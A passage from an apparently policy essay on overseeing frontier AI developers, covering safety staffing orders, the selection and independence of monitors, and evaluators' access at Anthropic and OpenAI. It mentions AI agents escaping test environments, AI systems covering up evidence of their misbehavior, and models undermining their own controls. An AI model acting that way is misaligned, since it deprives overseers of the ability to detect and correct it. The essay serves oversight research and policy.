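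Apple and Meta both had to have such a team by March 2024. In April 2025 the European Commission fined both companies under the Digital Markets Act. It fined Apple €500 million over limits on how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million over making users choose between paying a fee and accepting personalized advertising. Both companies' leaders had presumably set these policies. A compliance officer with good access to the board could have objected but could not have overruled the board.

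### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

AI safety researchers need computing power as well as colleagues, because many of their experiments involve training or running large models. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that allocation. It got far less, from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that one person said nobody had settled whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's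 summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the pledge and folded its work into wider research (Goldman, 2024).

No authority had ordered any of this, so OpenAI broke no legal duty. But the pledge's wording would have made a poor order even if the company had meant to keep it, because the percentage applied to computing power secured by mid-2023, which was bound to become a small part of the total. If a company's capacity has since grown tenfold, 20 percent of the old amount is 2 percent of the new one, and 5 percent of the old amount is 0.5 percent of the new one. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a share of all the computing power used for research in each quarter. It would also have to specify who decides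 what the safety team runs, and give the monitor the usage records.

### Safety staff at AI companies in 2026

The companies don't publish how many people work on safety. A Bloomberg columnist asked the London firm Glass.ai to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but declined to supply their own. Anthropic, which was estimated to have 119 safety staff, said safety work was spread across its main teams.

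Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an engineer who makes a model less likely to deceive its users may not have "safety" in their job title. Glass.ai also counted some people generously, including temporary fellows and outsiders paid to report software flaws. The 3.4 percent figure is therefore very rough and could be too high or too low. The parties to a staffing order need to agree on who counts as safety staff before anyone can verify a headcount.

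OpenAI has had senior safety officers, but some have not stayed long. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, a post it had advertised at up to $555,000 a year (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). In July its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a reorganization. The safety teams now report to a vice-president in charge of both research and safety, the second such merger in under two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

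If the safety and research teams are combined, safety staff can hear about a risky experiment before it starts. But combining them gives one vice-president two goals that will sometimes conflict. The 2009 agreement tried to remove the same difficulty at Pfizer. A regulator could leave the teams together and still let the safety officer bypass the vice-president and go directly to the board.

Keeping safety staff may be as hard as hiring them. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led Anthropic's research on safeguards and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. A hiring order should therefore also require the company to replace safety staff who leave, and the monitor should interview them as they depart.

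### Who should count

Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, and the companies often recruit from each other. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic a month before Scandinaro moved to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. If Developer A had to find 120 more specialists, that would be about a third of the number Glass.ai found at all four companies combined. It could probably hire many of them from its rivals by paying more. The regulator would then count the order as a success even though it had made other developers less safe.

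A longer deadline would help, because the company could train capable engineers from other fields. Letting it transfer its own employees would also help, as long as they really change jobs. A ban on transfers would stop the company from just relabelling existing staff, but it would also keep a good security engineer at Developer A from moving to containment, where she may be more useful than anyone the company could hire.

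Companies can also give safety research to AI agents, so it is an open question whether agents should count as staff. The argument for counting them is that the order is meant to get the work done, and an agent may run experiments in a night that would take a person weeks. If the order doesn't count agents, the company may hire people it doesn't need.

The objections to counting AI agents as safety staff are stronger, at least when the order sets a headcount. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, so counting them would make the headcount meaningless. An agent can't answer to a regulator for a bad decision, or resign over one. It may also share the faults of the models it is checking. Automated research fits better under a duty to devote computing power to safety, with named employees responsible for reviewing the results.

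### Developer A doubles its safety team

Suppose the regulator concludes that Developer A's 120 safety staff are overstretched, and orders the company to employ at least 240 within 12 months. The company hires 40 people and gives safety titles to 80 existing employees, including reliability engineers, content moderators and lawyers, without changing the work those 80 do.

Developer A now has 240 safety staff on its payroll, so it has met the order. But the number of people actually working on safety has risen from 120 to 160, an increase of one third instead of the doubling that the regulator wanted. Nobody has necessarily lied, because a reliability engineer does help to keep systems safe in a sense, and the order did not define which kind of safety it meant.

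A better clause would read:

> Within 12 months, Developer A must employ 120 full-time safety staff in addition to the 120 people listed in the annex, and must replace anyone on that list who leaves. A person counts only if they spend at least 80 percent of their working time testing, containing or monitoring Developer A's models. Anyone Developer A already employed on the date of this order counts only after handing their previous duties to somebody else. Contractors and AI agents do not count.

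Under this wording, the 80 relabelled employees fail both the time rule and the handover rule, so Developer A has 40 of the 120 people it needs. The monitor can establish this by interviewing a sample of employees and checking what they worked on last month. The company can still move a willing engineer into safety, but it has to take her off her old work.

Hiring 120 people at once would take experienced staff away from their own work. If each new hire needs five hours a week of an experienced colleague's time, the 120 hires would take up 600 hours a week, equal to the full time of 15 of the original 120 staff. For some months, the team might get less done on each test than before. The regulator could instead require 40 hires every six months for 18 months, and let the company argue for a smaller total if the first 40 clear the backlog.

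If each new employee costs $400,000 a year, all 120 would cost $48 million a year, and managers could still ignore them. The order should therefore also let the named officer suspend a test. Only the chief executive could restart it, after sending written reasons to the board and the regulator. The company would also have to give the regulator 30 days' notice before dismissing the officer. These terms place very little burden on the company unless it wants to run a test that the officer thinks is dangerous.

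## Choosing and paying the monitor

The named officer still works for Developer A, so the regulator also needs a monitor to check whether the officer is doing the job. In the first draft of the order, the monitor is a firm that the regulator approves. In practice, Developer A would probably propose the firm and pay its bills, as companies under American monitorships usually do. This costs the regulator nothing and lets the company avoid a firm it couldn't work with. But it gives the monitor reasons to be lenient, because the company can complain about the monitor's fees and may offer it other work later.

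Suppose a consulting firm expects a profit of $2 million from monitoring Developer A for three years, and Developer A may then hire it for other work worth $10 million in profit. If a candid but harsh final report would cut the chance of getting that work from 40 percent to 10 percent, it would cost the firm $3 million in expected profit, more than the firm earns from the whole monitorship. The firm's partners could avoid that loss without lying, by giving Developer A the benefit of the doubt when findings are ambiguous, as findings about why an AI agent escaped often will be.

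### Ways to choose and pay

An authority can change who picks the monitor, who pays, or both.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company proposes, authority approves | The authority can reject an obvious conflict | The company leaves demanding firms off its list |
| Authority appoints | The company can't shop for a lenient monitor | Officials may favor people they know |
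| Court appoints | Neither side controls the choice | The judge may know little about the field, and there has to be a court case |
| Random draw from a qualified pool | Nobody can trade the appointment for a favor | It needs several suitable candidates |
| Payment from a fund that the authority controls | The company can't delay or withhold fees | The monitor may still hope for later work |

By 2007, American authorities had tried most of these ways of choosing a monitor. Corporate Counsel (2007), a magazine for company lawyers, examined 28 Justice Department agreements that required one. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb chose, subject to the prosecutor's consent, a former judge who was already working with it. The software company Computer Associates proposed five candidates, the prosecutor cut the list to three, and a judge chose one. A court advertised for someone to monitor the New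 York Racing Association. The defense company ITT had no say in the choice, as part of its punishment.

At least 17 of the 25 monitors were former federal prosecutors. They may have been less inclined than consultants to please the company, but the prosecutors who picked them were often choosing among former colleagues. In the best-known scandal, Chris Christie, then the US attorney for New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft's firm to monitor Zimmer, a medical device maker under investigation for paying kickbacks to doctors. Ashcroft had been attorney general while Christie was a prosecutor. There was no bidding, and no judge reviewed the choice.

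In *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Todd Haugh and Hui Chen recount how Ashcroft's firm charged Zimmer $750,000 a month as its monitor, plus $250,000 a month in expenses that included private flights. The total came to between $28 million and $52 million, and each payment request had a single line for services rendered. "This is a ransom note not a billing statement," one congressman said. A few years later Zimmer agreed to another monitor after bribing foreign officials, and it then broke that agreement too.

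### Justice Department policy since 2008

On March 7, 2008, four days before Congress held its first hearing on corporate monitors, the Justice Department issued principles for choosing them. A US attorney could no longer select a monitor alone. A committee had to consider the candidates, and the deputy attorney general's office had to approve the choice. The company also had to promise not to hire the monitor for at least a year after the job ended.

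These rules dealt with favoritism more than cost. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies were worried about monitors' fees and the scope of the monitors' work. Some companies didn't know whether the Justice Department would step in if they disagreed with the monitor. In 2010 the department told prosecutors to explain in each agreement what role it could play in such disputes.

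Later changes mostly concerned when to use a monitor. In 2018 the department's Criminal Division said it would favor one only where there was a clear need and the benefits justified the cost. In 2021 the Biden administration withdrew any suggestion that monitors should be exceptional, and in 2022 it told prosecutors to start with no presumption for or against one. In 2023 the Criminal Division lengthened the ban on hiring a former monitor from two years to three.

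The Criminal Division's memorandum of May 12, 2025, was mainly about cost. It told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's expense against the likely benefit, cap hourly rates, approve a budget in advance, and meet with the company and the monitor together at least twice a year. The division also reviewed each of its existing monitorships and ended some early.

A budget would have stopped invoices like Ashcroft's, but it can also help a company resist scrutiny. A monitor who finds a new problem must ask for more money to pursue it, and the company can object. The memorandum had the company nominate the candidates, so the original conflict remains.

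Haugh and Chen would go further and have authorities invite candidates publicly. Boeing's plea agreement provided for a public invitation, but a judge rejected the agreement over its terms for selecting the monitor. Haugh and Chen also want a federal Office of Monitorships to develop common methods, and they would pay monitors for measurable improvements in the company's conduct instead of by the hour. This would remove the incentive to prolong the work, but the monitor would earn more by reporting that the company had improved.

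### When banks hired their own reviewers

In April 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire independent consultants to review their foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. The consultants were supposed to identify borrowers the companies had harmed, for instance by foreclosing on somebody who was keeping up with an agreed repayment plan. The companies chose and paid the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval.

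By January 2013 the consultants had earned roughly $2 billion from this Independent Foreclosure Review, and no borrower had received any compensation. The regulators then abandoned most of the reviews. Thirteen companies agreed to pay 4.2 million borrowers $3.6 billion in cash, less than twice what the consultants had earned. Payments averaged about $860 and ranged from $300 to $125,000, depending on broad categories such as how far the foreclosure had gone. Most borrowers therefore never learned whether the company had wronged them.

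The GAO blamed the complexity of the reviews, overly broad guidance and too little checking for consistency. Different consultants used different methods, so borrowers with the same complaint could have received different answers. These findings suggest bad planning more than bias, so the episode is weak evidence that the consultants favored the companies. It better illustrates a problem with fees, which is that a firm that bills for its time loses money if it warns the regulator that a review has become too big to finish.

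New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, found clearer signs of bias. One of its cases involved Promontory, a consulting firm with many former regulators on its staff, which had earned more than $900 million from the foreclosure reviews. Promontory had also reported to regulators on Standard Chartered, a British bank that had moved money for Iranian clients. In August 2015 the department accused Promontory of toning down those reports and leaving out warning signs, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers. Promontory first said it would go to court, but within weeks it paid $15 million, agreed not to take on certain new work for six months, and acknowledged that some of its conduct had not met the department's requirements.

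Two larger firms had already settled similar cases:

- Deloitte paid $10 million in 2013 and accepted a one-year suspension. It had removed a recommendation from a report on Standard Chartered after the bank objected.
- PwC paid $25 million in 2014 and accepted a two-year suspension over a report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. A draft had said PwC would have worked differently if it had known earlier about the bank's instructions to strip information from payment messages. The final version said the instructions would not have affected the data.

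These firms were consultants rather than monitors under an order, but regulators relied on their reports much as they would on a monitor's. The department could prove the changes because it obtained drafts and emails, so an order should require a monitor to keep every draft and a record of who commented on it.

Standard Chartered later had a more independent monitor, which the department chose in 2012 and the bank paid. The monitor found that the bank's system for spotting suspicious payments was missing many of them, and in 2014 the department fined the bank $300 million. One case proves little, but here a monitor reported a serious failing at the company paying it, and that company had not been able to choose a different monitor.

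### The Gujarat experiment

The banking cases can't show how the same consultants would have behaved under a different system. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of changing the system for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its license. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly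 40,000 to carry out.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed the audits at the other 233 in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
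4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but high enough to be believable. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limits, compared with about 5 percent under the new system.

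Duflo and colleagues found that when an audit firm worked under both systems at once, it reported more pollution at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. This is probably the most useful result for an authority choosing a monitor, because it suggests that checking a firm's reputation isn't enough if the firm still depends on the company it monitors.

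Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audit visits. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the drop in air pollution was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The size of the effect also depends on a few extreme readings, since it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent.

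Honest reports put the dirtiest plants at the most risk, because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. If the board had ignored the reports, making them honest might have changed nothing.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments themselves helped, but that comparison was not randomized.

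The experiment is strong evidence that licensed auditors may falsify reports for the clients who pay them, and that changing how they are chosen, paid and checked can quickly make them more honest. It is weaker evidence that the same system would work for AI companies. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers needed. The colleges could repeat a measurement with the same equipment at the same pipe. There are only a few frontier AI developers, no instrument measures whether a test environment is secure, and the company may be testing a different model by the time a second team arrives.

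A second team could still reread a random sample of Developer A's logs and repeat some of the monitor's attacks on a saved copy of the test environment. These checks would expose a monitor that skipped work or left an escape out of its report. They might not reveal a weakness that both teams overlooked.

### Accenture and METR

One of the two outside evaluators Anthropic has engaged is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Faculty specialists would work inside the company and test its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

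Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on its AI model, Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

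There is a case for using Accenture anyway. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports Anthropic's argument that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. Accenture also has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business much more easily than a small evaluator could. That may not be enough to keep it independent, since Deloitte and PwC also had many other clients when they changed reports for banks.

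METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has no such commercial partnership. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes from foundations, individual donors and some government money, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. In October 2026, six of its staff began working inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees.

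Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that critics see links between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that METR came from. METR replies that it takes no money from the companies, but this answers only part of the criticism. People who share friends and beliefs with a company's staff may trust its explanations too readily. They may also take the dangers more seriously than a consultant would, so it isn't obvious which way the ties would bias them.

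METR also depends on the companies for access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of AI systems and companies' safety work, 19 of which it carried out in partnership with a company. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. A developer unhappy with a report could make the next one much harder to write by restricting access, without withdrawing any funding.

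On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set out three minimum conditions:

- No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier developer.
- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

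Accenture appears to fail the second condition, while METR appears to meet all three. The conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, and they don't cover personal ties or an evaluator's need for continued access. The third condition would rule out Haugh and Chen's idea of paying monitors for measured improvement. Gujarat's accuracy bonus is arguably acceptable, because it rewarded readings that matched the repeat check, whether the results were good or bad.

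None of this shows that either evaluator has softened a report. For a monitor under an order, a regulator could avoid Accenture's conflict by rejecting any firm that sells the company's products. It would have more trouble finding qualified people with no connection to anyone at a frontier developer.

### The small pool

Most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies that build the models, according to an article in Fortune (2026). METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Some evaluators have more money than before, but training experienced staff takes longer than raising the money to pay them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown from eight employees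 to about 30 this year.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that METR's six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that large banks get teams of resident examiners. A regulator that appointed six monitors to each of five developers would need 30 people, more than half of METR's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organizations, but the shortage of people makes that hard to avoid.

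Strict conflict rules would shrink the pool further. A ban on anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past five years would exclude many of the people who know how test environments fail. The regulator could be strict about current interests, such as shares, unvested stock or a pending job offer, and require disclosure of past ones. It could also borrow engineers from a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or pair a law firm experienced in investigations with engineers who know how to attack a sandbox.

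The FRONTIER Act would let the government license independent verification organizations. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom, which helped draft the bill, developed the idea. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depended on AI companies for revenue might start approving whatever they saw. In September 2026 California enacted a framework for such organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. The registry could eventually supply the pool for a random draw. A license alone would not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors also had licenses.

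### A selection clause for Developer A

Developer A's regulator could replace the fourth term of its order with this:

> The regulator invites applications publicly and lists every firm that has the necessary skills. It excludes any firm that has sold services to Developer A, or sold Developer A's products, in the past three years. Nobody assigned to the work may hold a financial interest in any frontier developer. The regulator draws the monitor by lot from the list. If fewer than three firms qualify, the regulator chooses one and publishes its reasons. Developer A pays each year's budget in advance into a fund that the regulator controls, and the regulator pays the monitor a fixed fee. A second firm repeats a random fifth of the monitor's checks. The monitor loses 15 percent of its total fee if it has concealed or understated a problem. Only the regulator may dismiss the monitor. Developer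 A may not hire the monitor, or anyone who worked on the monitorship, for three years after it ends.

If the fee is $10 million a year, the monitor would have $4.5 million at stake over three years. A monitor that softened one finding would have a one-in-five chance of losing that money, an expected cost of $900,000. That is well below the $3 million that candor could cost it in the earlier example, so the repeat checks wouldn't be enough without the ban on later work. A monitor that softened five findings would be caught about two times in three, for an expected cost of about $3 million.

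Developer A might reasonably object that a lottery could give it a monitor who also works for a rival and might leak its research. The regulator could let the developer challenge a firm before the draw by giving evidence of a specific conflict, but not just because it prefers another firm.

At first the list would probably contain one or two names, and the regulator would have to choose the monitor. If the only capable firm already sold Developer A's products, the regulator should use the fund to hire its own engineers.

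## Giving the monitor access and a right to publish

Even an independent monitor learns little if the company decides what the monitor may see. The first version of Developer A's order requires the monitor to check the containment procedure, the training records and the log. Developer A's lawyers could argue that this entitles the monitor only to those documents. Under that reading, the monitor couldn't enter the test environment, talk to an engineer alone or publish what it found. Apple had some success with a similar argument in 2014.

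### Apple's dispute with its monitor

In July 2013, federal judge Denise Cote ruled that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered the company to improve its antitrust policies and training, and in October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor those improvements for two years. Apple was appealing and had not agreed to a monitor.

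Apple and Bromwich quarreled almost at once. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15 percent administrative fee, and his bill for the first two weeks came to about $138,000. He also asked to interview senior executives and directors, including some who Apple said had nothing to do with e-books. Apple accused him of running a wide-ranging investigation at its expense and asked Cote to remove him. Bromwich answered that Apple had given him far less access than he had received over a similar period in three earlier monitorships, and Cote kept him on.

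In February 2014 an appeals court let Apple's antitrust monitor continue, but under a narrow reading of his powers that the government had accepted. He could assess whether Apple had suitable compliance policies and had explained them to its staff, but could not investigate whether employees were obeying the antitrust laws. He could demand documents and interviews relevant to that assessment.

A monitor with that limit would struggle to detect paper compliance. At Developer A, it could confirm that every engineer had attended containment training, but it couldn't look for escapes that nobody had logged. The regulator can avoid this by assigning the monitor to find out whether agents are escaping and giving it whatever access that reasonably requires.

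Apple's monitorship ended on schedule in 2015. The Justice Department said the company had improved its compliance program but had never really cooperated with Bromwich. A company can evidently satisfy an order while fighting the monitor, at least if the order covers only policies and training.

### What the monitor needs to reach

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system it uses to monitor its agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". Escorts protect secrets, but they also see which engineers a visitor talks to. An independent monitor needs its own pass to the company's offices and the right to arrive unannounced, as the engineering colleges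 did at the plants in Gujarat.

**Documents.** A company that chooses which documents to hand over can provide thousands of pages and still leave out the most important one. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of the four assessors that OpenAI admitted in November. It can ask for more material as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. But in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The same rule would burden Developer A only if it refused a request. Its monitor should also be able to appeal a refusal to the regulator.

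With full read-only access, the monitor can search the logs itself instead of relying on records the company selects. It also needs to know that the logs are complete. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems had begun covering up evidence of misbehavior, and urged companies to protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems.

**Interviews.** Employees can tell a monitor what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, "They tell you what you're missing." An engineer who knows that Developer A skipped a test probably won't mention it with the company's lawyer in the room. The order can allow her to bring her own lawyer if she wants one. The company should be able to correct factual errors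 afterwards, but the monitor shouldn't have to reveal who it spoke to.

**Training runs.** Outside evaluators mostly used to test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that the danger often depends on the company's controls as much as on the model. Developer A's monitor should therefore receive notice of each large training run and be able to query checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through.

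Engineers tend to mention something odd to each other in internal messages before anyone writes an incident report. Von Arx points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its staff's Slack conversations. There are fair reasons to limit a monitor's access, since the messages also contain gossip and personal matters, and employees who think an outsider reads everything may switch to their private phones. The monitor could start with the channels about testing and containment, and search the rest only for terms related to a suspected escape.

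### Trade secrets and legal privilege

AI companies worry that evaluators could leak their secrets to competitors. The worry has some basis, since evaluators can be indiscreet or get hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same facts may be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging a danger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who said this had led to disputes and redactions.

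The monitor can address most of the risk by reading secrets on the company's devices in a secure room and having its staff promise not to join a competitor for a year or two. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. With these precautions, the company has little reason to withhold information, except perhaps details that have no bearing on the order. For example, a monitor usually doesn't need to know a model's architecture to attack the sandbox it runs in.

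Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. If Developer A showed a privileged document to its monitor, people suing the company might argue that it had given up the privilege and must give them the document too. Congress has let banks give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. It has not given AI companies the same protection for documents they share with a monitor.

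A company might also use privilege to shield too much, by having its lawyers run every incident investigation and then claiming that the resulting reports are privileged. (California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of incidents, though the press accounts don't attribute this to privilege.) Privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts, so the order could require Developer A's engineers to write a factual record of each escape within 48 hours, separately from any legal advice, and send it straight to the monitor.

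### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's six staff started work at Anthropic in October 2026. A month later OpenAI announced its four assessors, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
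- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will look for unwanted behavior during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two sides were still discussing a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
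- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception are good enough.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms Apollo and Transluce accepted at OpenAI. The Anthropic column is based on Reuters and on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The OpenAI column is based on Transluce, on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), and on Apollo's terms as thezvi quotes them.

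| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Questions agreed with OpenAI in advance |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Selected models, tests and training records |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | From Apollo, information that is technically hard to supply, a security risk or a trade secret, but not findings that are merely unfavorable |
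| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Both write their own conclusions, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence; both assessors may explain the effect |

Anthropic has given these rights only to METR. The company is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Apollo's publication terms at OpenAI look better than SecureBio's at Anthropic.

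Apollo's rules on conversations are the strictest part of either arrangement. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects readers from an employee's mistakes. But to get confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if the employee works in a small team, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still report that it declined.

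### Criticism, and three dismissals

Much of the criticism compares the November terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to outside evaluators in September. Transluce acknowledges that its own access is "not comparable" to this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) thezvi calls the assessments valuable, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A monitor's main job would be to check that kind of compliance.

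OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, which gives some support to the claim that this is only a beginning.

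According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees before the announcement who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason was that they had improperly shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the attack. He wrote that OpenAI was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

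The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. A company can reasonably punish someone who gives secrets to people not entitled to them. But even if the dismissals were justified, the remaining employees now have a reason to be careful around assessors. At Developer A, the order could remove that reason by stating that employees don't breach their duty of confidentiality by telling the monitor anything in good faith, and that the company may not punish them for it.

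### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's position with that of resident examiners. At a big American bank, a team of examiners works under a lead examiner, often in the bank's own building. They read the same reports as managers and directors, meet the people who run each business, and bring in specialists for subjects such as cybersecurity. When they find a weakness, they demand in writing that the bank fix it, then check whether it has. They also rate the bank, and a poor rating can stop it from expanding.

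Bank examiners have legal access to all of a bank's affairs and can question its staff under oath. Corruptly obstructing them is a crime. To keep examiners from becoming too friendly with the bank, agencies rotate them, and a senior examiner generally can't take a job there for a year after leaving the agency.

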